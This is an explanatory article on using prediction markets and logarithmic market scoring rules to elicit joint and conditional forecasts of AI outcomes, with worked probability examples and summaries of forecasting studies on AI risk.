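# Eliciting joint and conditional forecasts of AI outcomes with prediction markets on combinations of events

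## What is a joint or conditional forecast, and how can a market produce one?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The basic contract, called a security, pays 1 unit (a dollar, or a point in a play-money market) if the event happens and nothing otherwise. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015), a presentation of the science and technology market of that name, gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if Amazon delivers its first package by drone by the end of 2017.

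That contract covers a single yes/no question, as do most prediction markets. A joint forecast gives a probability for several events together, for instance that AI systems reach some capability milestone and a serious AI incident also occurs. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs. Estimating whether incidents are more likely if models are more capable requires a conditional forecast, which a market price for incidents alone doesn't provide.

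### Prices as probabilities

If a trader thinks an event has a 30% chance, a security on it is worth 0.30 to them on average, so they expect to gain by buying below that price and selling above it. Other traders do the same based on their own opinions, and the price settles where buying and selling balance. A price of 0.25 is therefore usually read as a market forecast of 25%.

The economist Charles Manski questioned this reading in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004). He assumed that traders are indifferent to risk, so each stakes their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief. At a price of 0.33, a buyer's budget pays for twice as many contracts as a seller's budget can cover, so the market balances only if sellers outnumber buyers two to one. The price is then the 67th percentile of traders' beliefs, which could be some way from the average.

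Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this assumption is about the most extreme available. In a standard model of cautious traders (logarithmic utility, where a given loss hurts more the less money a trader has), the price exactly equals the average belief, weighted by wealth if wealth and beliefs are correlated. With other levels of caution and beliefs spread over ten percentage points, they found that the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap grows when beliefs are more dispersed and when the price is close to 0 or 1. The second condition matters for joint forecasts because a combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them. Prices for combinations will therefore tend to be low, where they are least reliable as estimates of the average belief.

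Each trade also needs someone to take the other side, and on an exchange that is another trader. Buyers post the prices they'll pay, sellers post the prices they'll accept, and a trade happens when two offers meet. For example, one person puts up 0.25, the other puts up 0.75, and the winner takes the full unit. Kalshi and Polymarket, two large commercial platforms, work this way. Exchanges work well enough for popular questions but poorly for obscure ones. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, the economist Robin Hanson (2003) describes the worst case, in which one person has information about an event and everyone else knows they lack it. Nobody will trade with that person, so the price never reflects the information.

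An automated market maker avoids this problem. It is a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of any trade, and raises or lowers the price as people buy or sell. Well-informed traders make money from it on average, so a sponsor has to cover the losses. Hanson's formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), caps those losses in advance.

### Three events, eight states

Take three base events, each with a deadline at the end of 2027:

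- M: an AI system reaches a stated capability milestone.
- I: a serious AI incident occurs.
- L: a licensing law for AI developers passes.

The probabilities below are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The milestone has probability P(M) = 0.5. An incident has probability 0.4 if the milestone arrives and 0.1 if it doesn't. The law has probability 0.6 if there is an incident and 0.2 if there isn't. For simplicity, we also assume that once we know whether an incident occurred, learning whether the milestone arrived doesn't change the probability of the law.

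Multiplying along each path gives the full joint forecast. The top row, for example, is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12.

| Milestone (M) | Incident (I) | Law (L) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.12 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.08 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.06 |
| yes | no | no | 0.24 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.03 |
| no | yes | no | 0.02 |
| no | no | yes | 0.09 |
| no | no | no | 0.36 |

These eight rows are the outcome space, the list of all possible combinations of outcomes for the base events. The probability of any event defined by these combinations is the sum of the matching rows. The four rows with an incident give P(I) = 0.25, and the two with both milestone and incident sum to 0.20. A conditional forecast is a ratio of such sums. The chance of a law if the milestone arrives is the probability of both, 0.18, divided by the probability of the milestone, 0.5, which gives 0.36. If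 the milestone doesn't arrive, the chance of a law is 0.24.

Now suppose an exchange runs only two separate markets, M at 0.50 and I at 0.25, and that both prices are exactly right. How likely are the milestone and the incident together? The prices don't settle it. Perhaps incidents happen only in worlds where the milestone arrives, and then the joint probability is the whole 0.25. Perhaps they happen only in worlds where it doesn't, and then it is 0. The general limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, are

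max(0, P(M) + P(I) − 1) ≤ P(M and I) ≤ min(P(M), P(I)).

The upper limit holds because a combination can't be more likely than either part. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one of the two occurs is P(M) + P(I) − P(M and I), which can't exceed 1. The same two prices allow any value of P(I given M) from 0 to 0.5. So a milestone might double the risk of an incident or eliminate it, and the two prices would be the same either way, even if both markets were perfectly informed. Multiplying the prices (0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125) assumes that the events are independent, which is usually in doubt.

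More trading in the same two markets won't determine the probability of the combination. The Fréchet bounds are a special case of Bruno de Finetti's fundamental theorem of prevision. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) explains that consistent probabilities for some events limit the probability of a further event to an interval, and that every value in the interval is equally consistent with them. To narrow the interval, somebody has to trade on the combination itself.

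### Betting on "if"

The simplest way to do that is to list a security on "M and I". If it trades at 0.20 while M trades at 0.50, the conditional forecast is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. A market can also trade the conditional directly as a called-off bet, which is a bet on I that the market refunds if M does not occur. Someone who buys this bet at 0.40 faces three possible outcomes.

| What happens | Buyer paid | Buyer receives | Net | Probability |
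|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone and incident | 0.40 | 1 | +0.60 | 0.20 |
| Milestone, no incident | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| No milestone | 0.40 | 0.40 (refund) | 0 | 0.50 |

On average the buyer gains 0.20 × 0.60 and loses 0.30 × 0.40. Both equal 0.12, so the bet is fair at 0.40, and only at that price. In general, a price q is fair if P(M and I) × (1 − q) = P(M and not I) × q, which gives q = P(M and I)/P(M), the textbook definition of conditional probability. De Finetti instead defined a conditional forecast as the price at which someone would take either side of a bet that counts only if the condition occurs, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) describe in *Dominating countably many forecasts*.

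If a market already trades combinations, a trader can make a called-off bet using ordinary securities. Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018) build one from two securities in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*. In the running example, the first pays 1 if M and I both occur, and costs 0.20. The second pays 0.40 if M does not occur, and costs 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Together they cost 0.40 and produce the receipts in the table. Hanson gets the same net result by swapping 0.40 of a security on M for one security on "M and I".

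A called-off bet lets people use what they know about one event without having to forecast the other. A specialist in AI incidents may have no idea when the milestone will arrive, but can still bet because the bet carries no risk on M. However, in this example the bet is refunded half the time, and then nobody learns whether 0.40 was a good forecast. If the condition had a 2% chance, the bet would be refunded 98% of the time.

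Asking people for rough probability ranges and multiplying them can leave a wide range for the joint probability. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell de Finetti's example against this approach. If the probability that a doctor visits a patient is between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability that the doctor cures the patient, given a visit, is between 0.25 and 0.40, then the probability of a visit and a cure is between 0.20 and 0.38. After just one multiplication, the upper end is almost double the lower.

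### Prices that contradict each other

Once a market trades M, "M and I", and I given M, any two of the prices determine what the third should be, but the actual prices can disagree. Suppose M stands at 0.50 and "M and I" at 0.20, as before, but the called-off bet on I given M stands at 0.30. Each price looks reasonable by itself, but a trader can do the following.

| Trade | Milestone and incident | Milestone, no incident | No milestone |
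|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the called-off bet at 0.30 | +0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Sell "M and I" at 0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Buy 0.3 of a security on M at 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The trader makes 0.05 whatever happens and needs no opinion about AI. Such a set of bets is an arbitrage, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Prices are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the outcome space.

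The central theorem, which goes back to de Finetti, connects the two ideas. If the probability column in the table of states can be filled with non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and imply every price in the market, no arbitrage exists. If it can't, an arbitrage exists, and someone can find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits the first half, that coherent prices rule out arbitrage, to separate proofs by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955. Among its cautions is that the sure loss is only potential, because somebody has to place all the bets.

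Coherence is also a much weaker property than accuracy. A market that gave each of the eight states a probability of 1/8 would be coherent even if its traders knew nothing about the events.

### Paying one forecaster for honesty

A sponsor can also pay a single forecaster directly, using a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward or penalty. The rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they really believe. The oldest one in common use is the Brier score, from 1950, which sets the penalty as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for "happened" and 0 for "didn't". *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6. Saying 0.6 brings an expected penalty of 0.6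 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while saying 0.65 brings 0.2425. The squaring is essential, because if the penalty were the absolute difference, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for saying 0.6 and only 0.47 for saying 0.65, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

The logarithmic rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, and it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier rule does. A forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens takes an infinite penalty, where the Brier penalty would be 1. The logarithmic rule is convenient for joint forecasts because logarithms turn products into sums. The score for the top row of the table, ln 0.12, equals ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 + ln 0.6, with one term each for the milestone, the incident given the milestone, and the law given the incident.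 Scoring rules also provide a second argument for coherence, which doesn't involve a hostile bettor. Predd and colleagues proved that under any proper rule, for each incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better however events turn out, and that no forecast beats a coherent one in this way.

### How fast the table grows

Three yes/no events give eight states, and each further event can double that number. A table with one row per state therefore has up to 2ⁿ rows for n events, which is 1,024 for ten events, about a million for twenty, and about a billion for thirty. It has fewer if some combinations are logically impossible. A separate order book for every row would not work even at ten events, because hardly any row would attract a buyer and a seller at the same time. A single market maker can instead hold the whole table and use it to quote a price for any combination.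 Hanson, in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, calls this easy to implement for "millions of numbers or less", which means around twenty events.

Hanson estimated in 2003 that the full table could be stored for at most about thirty yes/no events. Better hardware raises this limit slowly, because a thousand times more memory allows only ten more events. Exact pricing is also provably computationally hard in general. Some tables can be specified with fewer numbers, though. Eight probabilities that must add up to 1 normally take seven numbers to specify, but the running example needed only five because the law depends on the milestone only through the incident.

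## Which combinations of AI outcomes are worth forecasting?

A list of 100 yes/no events about AI gives 9,900 questions of the form "how likely is A if B happens?" With three conditions instead of one, there are more than 15 million. Forecasters have time for only a few dozen, so someone has to choose which questions to ask.

Conditional forecasts can give early warning by linking what AI systems can do in 2027, which people can check soon, to outcomes in 2100, which nobody can check for decades. Joint forecasts can show whether events are likely to occur together, which matters because a regulator who treats them as independent may prepare for too little. Conditional forecasts can also help explain a disagreement by showing which events would bring the two sides closer.

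### How much would an answer tell you?

The value of information of a question is how far, on average, someone expects its answer to move their forecast of another question. The Brier score gives a simple way to measure this. In the running example an incident has probability 0.25, so a forecaster who says 0.25 expects a penalty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is also the variance of the event. If they first learn whether the milestone arrived, their forecast moves to 0.4 or 0.1, with equal probability. The average squared move is

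0.5 × (0.4 − 0.25)² + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.25)² = 0.0225.

Learning M reduces the expected penalty by exactly this amount, 0.0225, which is 12% of the variance of 0.1875. The same calculation works for other pairs.

| Learn whether | To forecast | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| the milestone arrived | an incident | 12% |
| an incident occurred | the law | 14% |
| the milestone arrived | the law | 1.7% |

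Someone who cares about the licensing law should therefore ask about incidents first. The milestone affects the law only through the incident, so the shares multiply along the chain (0.12 × 0.143 = 0.017). Early signs of distant outcomes can lose most of their value this way.

Dramatic events also tend to make poor questions. An event with a 1% chance of happening would remove only 3% of the variance, even if it made an incident certain.

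The Forecasting Research Institute bases its measure on the logarithmic score instead. It divides the expected gain in that score from learning the answer to a question by the expected gain from learning the outcome being forecast. The latter equals the forecast's entropy, a logarithmic measure of uncertainty. In the running example, learning M cuts the entropy of the incident forecast from 0.811 bits to 0.720 on average, or by 11.3%. That is close to the 12% from squared error, but the two measures can differ widely when probabilities are very low.

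### Asking experts for questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to look for questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In interviews of about an hour, each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. Most interviews covered three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. There was a $1,000 prize for the best questions.

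The team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters rated all of them, spending about a minute on each, then spent about 20 minutes per question on a shortlist. Of the 75 questions, 13 received full ratings. For comparison, the same forecasters rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus, a site that scores people's probability forecasts, and Manifold, a play-money market. Eleven experts rated random selections from the shortlist. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about extinction that the answer to each question would remove.

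| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, votes or free movement, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
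| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned (acting as people intend), by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform question: OpenAI announces it has solved superintelligence alignment | 0.28% | not asked |
| Platform question: machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

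Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions for 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 they scored eleven times as high, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

The ninefold figure calls for caution, partly because the eight people who gave the final ratings had also helped pick the shortlist. The platform questions were included for their popularity, not their value of information, so a method designed to maximize that value ought to win. With eight raters, one person can also decide a ranking. For the question about people losing access to money or votes, one forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On the institute's measure, the question removes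 25% of this person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. With squared error, the outlier's score would have been about 5%, because a hundredfold rise from 0.1% is still fairly small in absolute terms. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers in the average, reasoning that one outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group.

The two groups also started with very different estimates of extinction, averaging 16.8% for the experts and 0.25% for the superforecasters. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Experts valued those too, but gave their highest scores to questions about alignment, and they learned much more from questions for 2050 and later than from those for 2030 (5.9% against 0.63%, p = .043). The condition that no aligned system exists raised the experts' estimates of extinction but lowered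 the superforecasters', possibly because the superforecasters took it to mean that no very capable AI existed at all.

The experts' estimates also rose, by a factor of 1.9 on average, if AI systems shut people out of money or votes by 2030. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was surprised because such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that concerned forecasters in another of its projects would lower their estimates after incidents in which AI killed many people. Different kinds of incident can move the same people's estimates in opposite directions, so "a serious incident" may be too vague a condition to forecast from.

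McCaslin and colleagues also collected true joint forecasts. Seven superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four high-scoring questions, and a probability of extinction given each one. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise by a factor of 10.7 if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times its starting value if none did. The task took so much work that the researchers didn't ask the experts to do it.

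Interviews are also expensive, and a language model may be a cheaper source of questions. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a small contest in 2023 in which people wrote questions that would help answer a harder one, and others rated the questions without knowing their origin. On average, questions from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, now an old model, scored higher than those written by people.

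### Which results would settle a disagreement?

The answer to a question can be informative to each group of forecasters without reducing the disagreement between them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in disagreement between two forecasters across both possible answers.

METR (2025), which evaluates AI capabilities, ran a pilot survey with the institute to look for such questions. Eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. The gap would nearly close, to 20.5% and 18%, if AI systems beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects. They would learn little from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected those scores by 2027.

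That is only half of the calculation, though. A coherent forecaster whose estimate rises from 8% to 18% when a result arrives must drop below 8% when it doesn't. The experts hardly moved, so without the result the gap would probably widen. (Group medians needn't obey this rule exactly.)

The pilot found no such question for the consequences of faster progress. Superforecasters put four extreme outcomes, such as a halving of world energy use in a year, below 0.5% each, and experts put them above 18%. The gap remained when forecasters assumed that the speed of progress tripled, or even rose tenfold. Experts generally took the condition to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on whether it did, so the groups were partly forecasting different scenarios.

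### Conditions that have come true

The shortlisted tree questions run until at least 2030, so nobody can yet check whether forecasters will update as they predicted, but a 2025 biosecurity study offers some earlier evidence. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Such errors matter for choosing questions because the value of information depends on the probability of the condition, which forecasters badly misjudged here.

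The panel also considered capabilities and safeguards together. Its median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. Treating that difference as the effect of the safeguards requires further assumptions.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed people before and after the result of a trial. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site randomly gave some of 153 novices access to language models while they attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with models and 12% of those with only the internet to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%.

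After hearing the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change after a large surprise. The trial may not account for all of the change, since participants had also seen one another's forecasts. They expected a larger change in the other direction, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat with newer models found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without.

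Economists have also answered conditional questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 accurate forecasters. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the economists gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance, and all groups associated faster progress with lower employment.

Headlines can easily leave out a forecast's condition. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. The median expert thought that condition was 80% likely, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

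### Conditional pairs

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters give two probabilities for a "child" event, one if a "parent" event happens and one if it doesn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition is met, much as a called-off bet counts only if its condition occurs. In the running example, the two probabilities would be 0.4 and 0.1. Together with the parent's probability of 0.5, they determine the probabilities of all four combinations of milestone and incident, and therefore the value of information.

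Metaculus later allowed numerical child questions. Its *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament built on conditional pairs, and its *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series for the trees study, has four pairs that link extinction to the study's most informative questions. Manifold also has conditional versions.

### What the platforms list now

Questions that combine AI outcomes remain unusual. McCaslin and colleagues collected 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms and found few that joined conditions on different themes, whereas 10 of the 25 alignment questions from their interviews did. The platform questions also focused more on capabilities and investment, and only 7% of their category labels were for harms from AI, compared with 20% for the interview questions. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned and Sempere published, has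 only a few explicit conditionals, such as how far computing power per dollar would fall if China invaded Taiwan.

Most AI markets in 2026 concern a single outcome. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* took many questions from Manifold, and its forecasts include whether an AI system would pass 90% on a software benchmark by the end of August. In October, Polymarket traders put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by year end at 6% (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). In November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had about $319,000 in trades. Polymarket has a section for combination contracts, but both of these markets concern a single outcome. *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (Webster, 2026) announced a new regulated market on AI's effects on people and businesses, run by the news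 site PYMNTS with Crypto.com.

A market on a single question doesn't show how the outcome depends on other events. One example is a Kalshi contract on which company will lead a coding leaderboard on December 31, 2026. In August, traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, while a panel of eight gave it a median of 35% and OpenAI 36.7%, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported. Seven of the panelists thought the lack of a new coding model in OpenAI's Codex line could decide the outcome. To estimate the conditional probability that OpenAI leads if it releases one, Kalshi would need a second contract on the release and a price for the two events together.

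## How does a market maker price any combination of outcomes?

A market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) can price any combination from a single table of states. When someone trades, the market maker updates the whole table, so the prices of related combinations change too. Hanson describes the rule both as a way for forecasters to take turns correcting a shared forecast and as a formula for selling securities. A trader's payoff is the same under either description.

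### A chain of forecasters

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, extends the logarithmic scoring rule from a single forecaster to a group. Anyone can change the current forecast, provided they pay the previous forecaster's score and accept their own score in return. Someone who moves the probability of a state from p to p′ therefore receives, if that state occurs,

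b ln p′ − b ln p = b ln(p′/p).

If the new forecast gives the state a lower probability, this number is negative and the forecaster pays. The liquidity parameter, b, sets the size of the stakes and is 100 in the examples below. Suppose a market on the incident alone opens at 0.50 and two people trade.

| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster moves 0.50 to 0.30 | −51.1 | +33.6 |
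| Second forecaster moves 0.30 to 0.25 | −18.2 | +6.9 |
| Sponsor pays in total | −69.3 | +40.5 |

The second forecaster pays the first one's score, so the two payments cancel out. The sponsor owes only b ln(last/first), which means a thousand forecasters cost no more than one who ends at the same probability. Each forecaster must deposit enough to cover their own largest possible loss, which is 51.1 for the first.

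Forecasters can't change the score they owe their predecessor, so they can raise their profit only by improving their own score. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, the best way to do that is to state what they believe. This holds for traders who care only about their average profit on the current trade. A cautious trader will move the price only part of the way to their true belief, and someone who plans to trade again may want to mislead the others first. In *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) note that honesty is still an equilibrium for traders who think ahead if their private information is independent once the outcome is known. Experts who have read the same leaked benchmark results wouldn't meet that condition.

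### The same rule as a price formula

Let qᵢ be the number of securities that traders hold on state i, each paying 1 if that state occurs. Let C be the cash they have paid for them. If state i occurs, traders have made qᵢ − C between them, apart from constants that depend on the opening prices. For this to match the logarithmic score in every state, we need

qᵢ − C = b ln pᵢ, or pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C)/b).

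The probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves only one possible value for C:

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(qᵢ/b)).

This is the cost function of the LMSR. Putting it back into the previous line gives the price of each state:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b).

A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). If state i occurs, their profit is

(q′ᵢ − qᵢ) − (C(q′) − C(q)) = b ln p′ᵢ − b ln pᵢ,

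which is exactly what the chain of forecasters pays. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, prove a more general version, in which other convex cost functions correspond to other scoring rules.

The price of a state is also the slope of C, meaning the cost per unit of a very small purchase. The price rises as someone buys, so a large order costs more per unit than the opening price. Splitting the order doesn't make it cheaper, because the total cost depends only on the holdings before and after. For the same reason, nobody can profit from a series of trades that returns the holdings to where they started.

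### Buying a combination

In the running example, the market's table gives "M and I" (the milestone and an incident) a probability of 0.20. This covers two states, one with the licensing law and one without. Buying 40 securities on the combination means buying 40 on each of the two states. The cost function then simplifies to

100 × ln(0.80 + 0.20 × e^(40/100)) = 9.38.

The new price is the second term divided by the sum, 0.298/1.098, or about 0.272. The buyer gains 30.6 if both events occur and loses 9.38 otherwise. The buyer pays an average of 0.235 per security, which is between the old and new prices.

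Every LMSR trade multiplies the probability of each state by exp(x/b), where x is the trader's profit in that state. Here the trade multiplies the probabilities of the two states with the milestone and an incident by 1.358, and those of the other six by 0.910. This raises P(M) from 0.50 to 0.545 and P(L) from 0.30 to 0.327, even though the buyer may have had no opinion about the law or about when the milestone would arrive.

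### Betting on one link

Suppose the buyer's information is about the link between the two events. They think an incident has a 60% chance if the milestone arrives, while the market's estimate is 40%. They can change the market's conditional probability directly.

| What happens | Profit | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone and incident | 100 ln(0.6/0.4) = +40.5 | 1.5 |
| Milestone, no incident | 100 ln(0.4/0.6) = −40.5 | 0.667 |
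| No milestone | 0 | 1 |

This amounts to buying about 81 called-off bets at an average price of 0.50. The next table compares the results of this trade and the earlier purchase, both starting from the original prices.

| | Before | After buying "M and I" | After the conditional bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.50 |
| P(I) | 0.25 | 0.317 | 0.35 |
| P(L) | 0.30 | 0.327 | 0.34 |
| P(I given M) | 0.40 | 0.499 | 0.60 |
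| P(L given I) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The conditional bet leaves P(M) at 0.50. The law becomes more likely, but only because incidents have become more likely.

Hanson proved that under the LMSR, a bet on A given B never changes P(B). For any third event C, it also doesn't change the probability of C given "A and B", "B without A", or "not B". Hanson calls this property modularity. It follows from the multiplication rule. The trader has no profit or loss in the states without B, so the rule multiplies their probabilities by 1. It multiplies the probabilities of all the states with both A and B by one number, and those of all the states with B but not A by another, so the relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

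The bet also preserves some independence relations. In the example, the law depended on the milestone only through the incident, and it still does after the bet.

With three or more states, only the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) has this property. Hanson proves this by considering a small fair swap between any two states and requiring that no other price change. This is possible only if, when the market maker sells securities on state i, the price of each other state j falls by pᵢpⱼ/b per security, and the LMSR is the only market scoring rule with that rate.

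The quadratic rule, which is the basis of the Brier score, shows what can go wrong. Take a market with three outcomes, "milestone and incident" at 0.20, "milestone, no incident" at 0.30 and "no milestone" at 0.50. A trader raises P(I given M) from 0.4 to 0.8 with a bet that makes no profit or loss if the milestone doesn't arrive. Under the quadratic rule, P(M) falls from 0.50 to 0.476, although the trader took no risk on it. (A move from 0.4 to 0.6 happens to leave P(M) alone, because the two probabilities are symmetric around one half.)

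Modularity lets people trade on the one link they know about. A specialist in AI regulation might raise P(L given I) from 0.6 to 0.8. The market maker then raises P(L) from 0.30 to 0.35, and the chance of a law if the milestone arrives from 0.36 to 0.44. It doesn't change the probabilities of the milestone or the incident, or the link between them. If the incident specialist also makes the conditional bet above, P(L) ends at 0.41, whichever specialist trades first.

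Traders still have to choose the right bet. Suppose the incident specialist raises P(I) directly from 0.25 to 0.35. The market maker then also raises P(M), to 0.54, because incidents are more common in worlds where the milestone arrives. That would be sensible if the specialist had heard about an actual incident but not what caused it, and wrong if they had only learned that developers' safeguards were weaker than people thought. Modularity also preserves false independence relations. If a law could follow the milestone without any incident, somebody has to bet on that before prices reflect it.

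### What the sponsor can lose

The sponsor pays b ln(q/p), where p and q are the opening and closing probabilities of the state that occurs. Since q can't exceed 1, the sponsor loses at most b ln(1/p). The sponsor loses this much if traders become certain of the right answer before the market closes.

If the market opens with all 2ⁿ states equally likely, each has probability 1/2ⁿ. The maximum loss is then

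b ln(2ⁿ) = b × n × ln 2.

Allowing bets on combinations doesn't increase the market maker's maximum loss, which is the same as for n separate LMSR markets on the individual events. The alternative is a separate market for every set of events, each listing all the ways that set can turn out. The table shows the maximum loss for both designs at b = 100.

| Events | States | One joint market | A separate market for every set |
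|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 208 | 832 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,386 | 727 million |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 6,931 | about 4 × 10³³ |

The subsidy for the joint market grows in proportion to the number of events, while the number of states doubles with each added event. A sponsor could easily afford the 6,931 for 100 events, but the price formula has one term for every state, and no computer can add up 10³⁰ terms.

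Separate markets avoid that sum, but their prices can contradict each other, and the market maker pays for the same information repeatedly. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) measured this cost in *LOPMM* by replaying trades from 83 basketball games on Kalshi, some with more than 300 base events. Offering combinations through separate LMSR markets would have lost $174,050 on top of the losses on single events. Their design, in which markets on larger combinations reuse information from smaller ones, would have gained $31. The replay assumes that people would have traded to the same prices under either design. Moshrefi and colleagues also warn that traders might find cycles of trades that repeatedly take money from the market maker in their design. The joint LMSR rules out such cycles.

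### Where to open the prices

Equal opening probabilities minimize the sponsor's worst-case loss, but they can waste money. If a question about a catastrophe opens at 50% when everyone agrees on about 1%, the first trader can make 68 units almost without risk by moving the price to 1%. Hanson therefore advises sponsors to open the market at their own best estimates.

If those estimates are correct, the expected cost is at most b times their entropy. For the eight states of the running example this is 174 units, compared with 208 if all states open at 1/8. It is also below the 187 that three separate markets would cost, because learning about one event reveals something about the others. The worst case is higher, though, because the least likely state, an incident with no law and no milestone, opens at 0.02. The sponsor would lose 100 ln 50 = 391 if traders foresaw it.

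The sponsor can lose more than the opening value of the cost function, C(q), if any of the opening quantities are negative. Brown and McCormick (2026) point this out in *Carroll Mechanisms*, though many accounts give that value as the maximum loss. One way to set the opening prices here is to set each qᵢ to 100 ln pᵢ. All eight quantities are then negative and C(q) is zero, but the sponsor could still lose 391.

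Brown and McCormick also show how to add a yes/no event while the market is running. The market maker splits every state in two and gives each half the old state's full quantity. The new event opens at a price of 0.50, and no existing price changes. Each addition raises the maximum loss by b ln 2, or 69 units here, and doubles the size of the table.

### What a correction is worth

If a trader moves the prices from p to their own beliefs p′, their expected profit according to those beliefs is b times

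D(p′, p) = Σ p′ᵢ ln(p′ᵢ/pᵢ).

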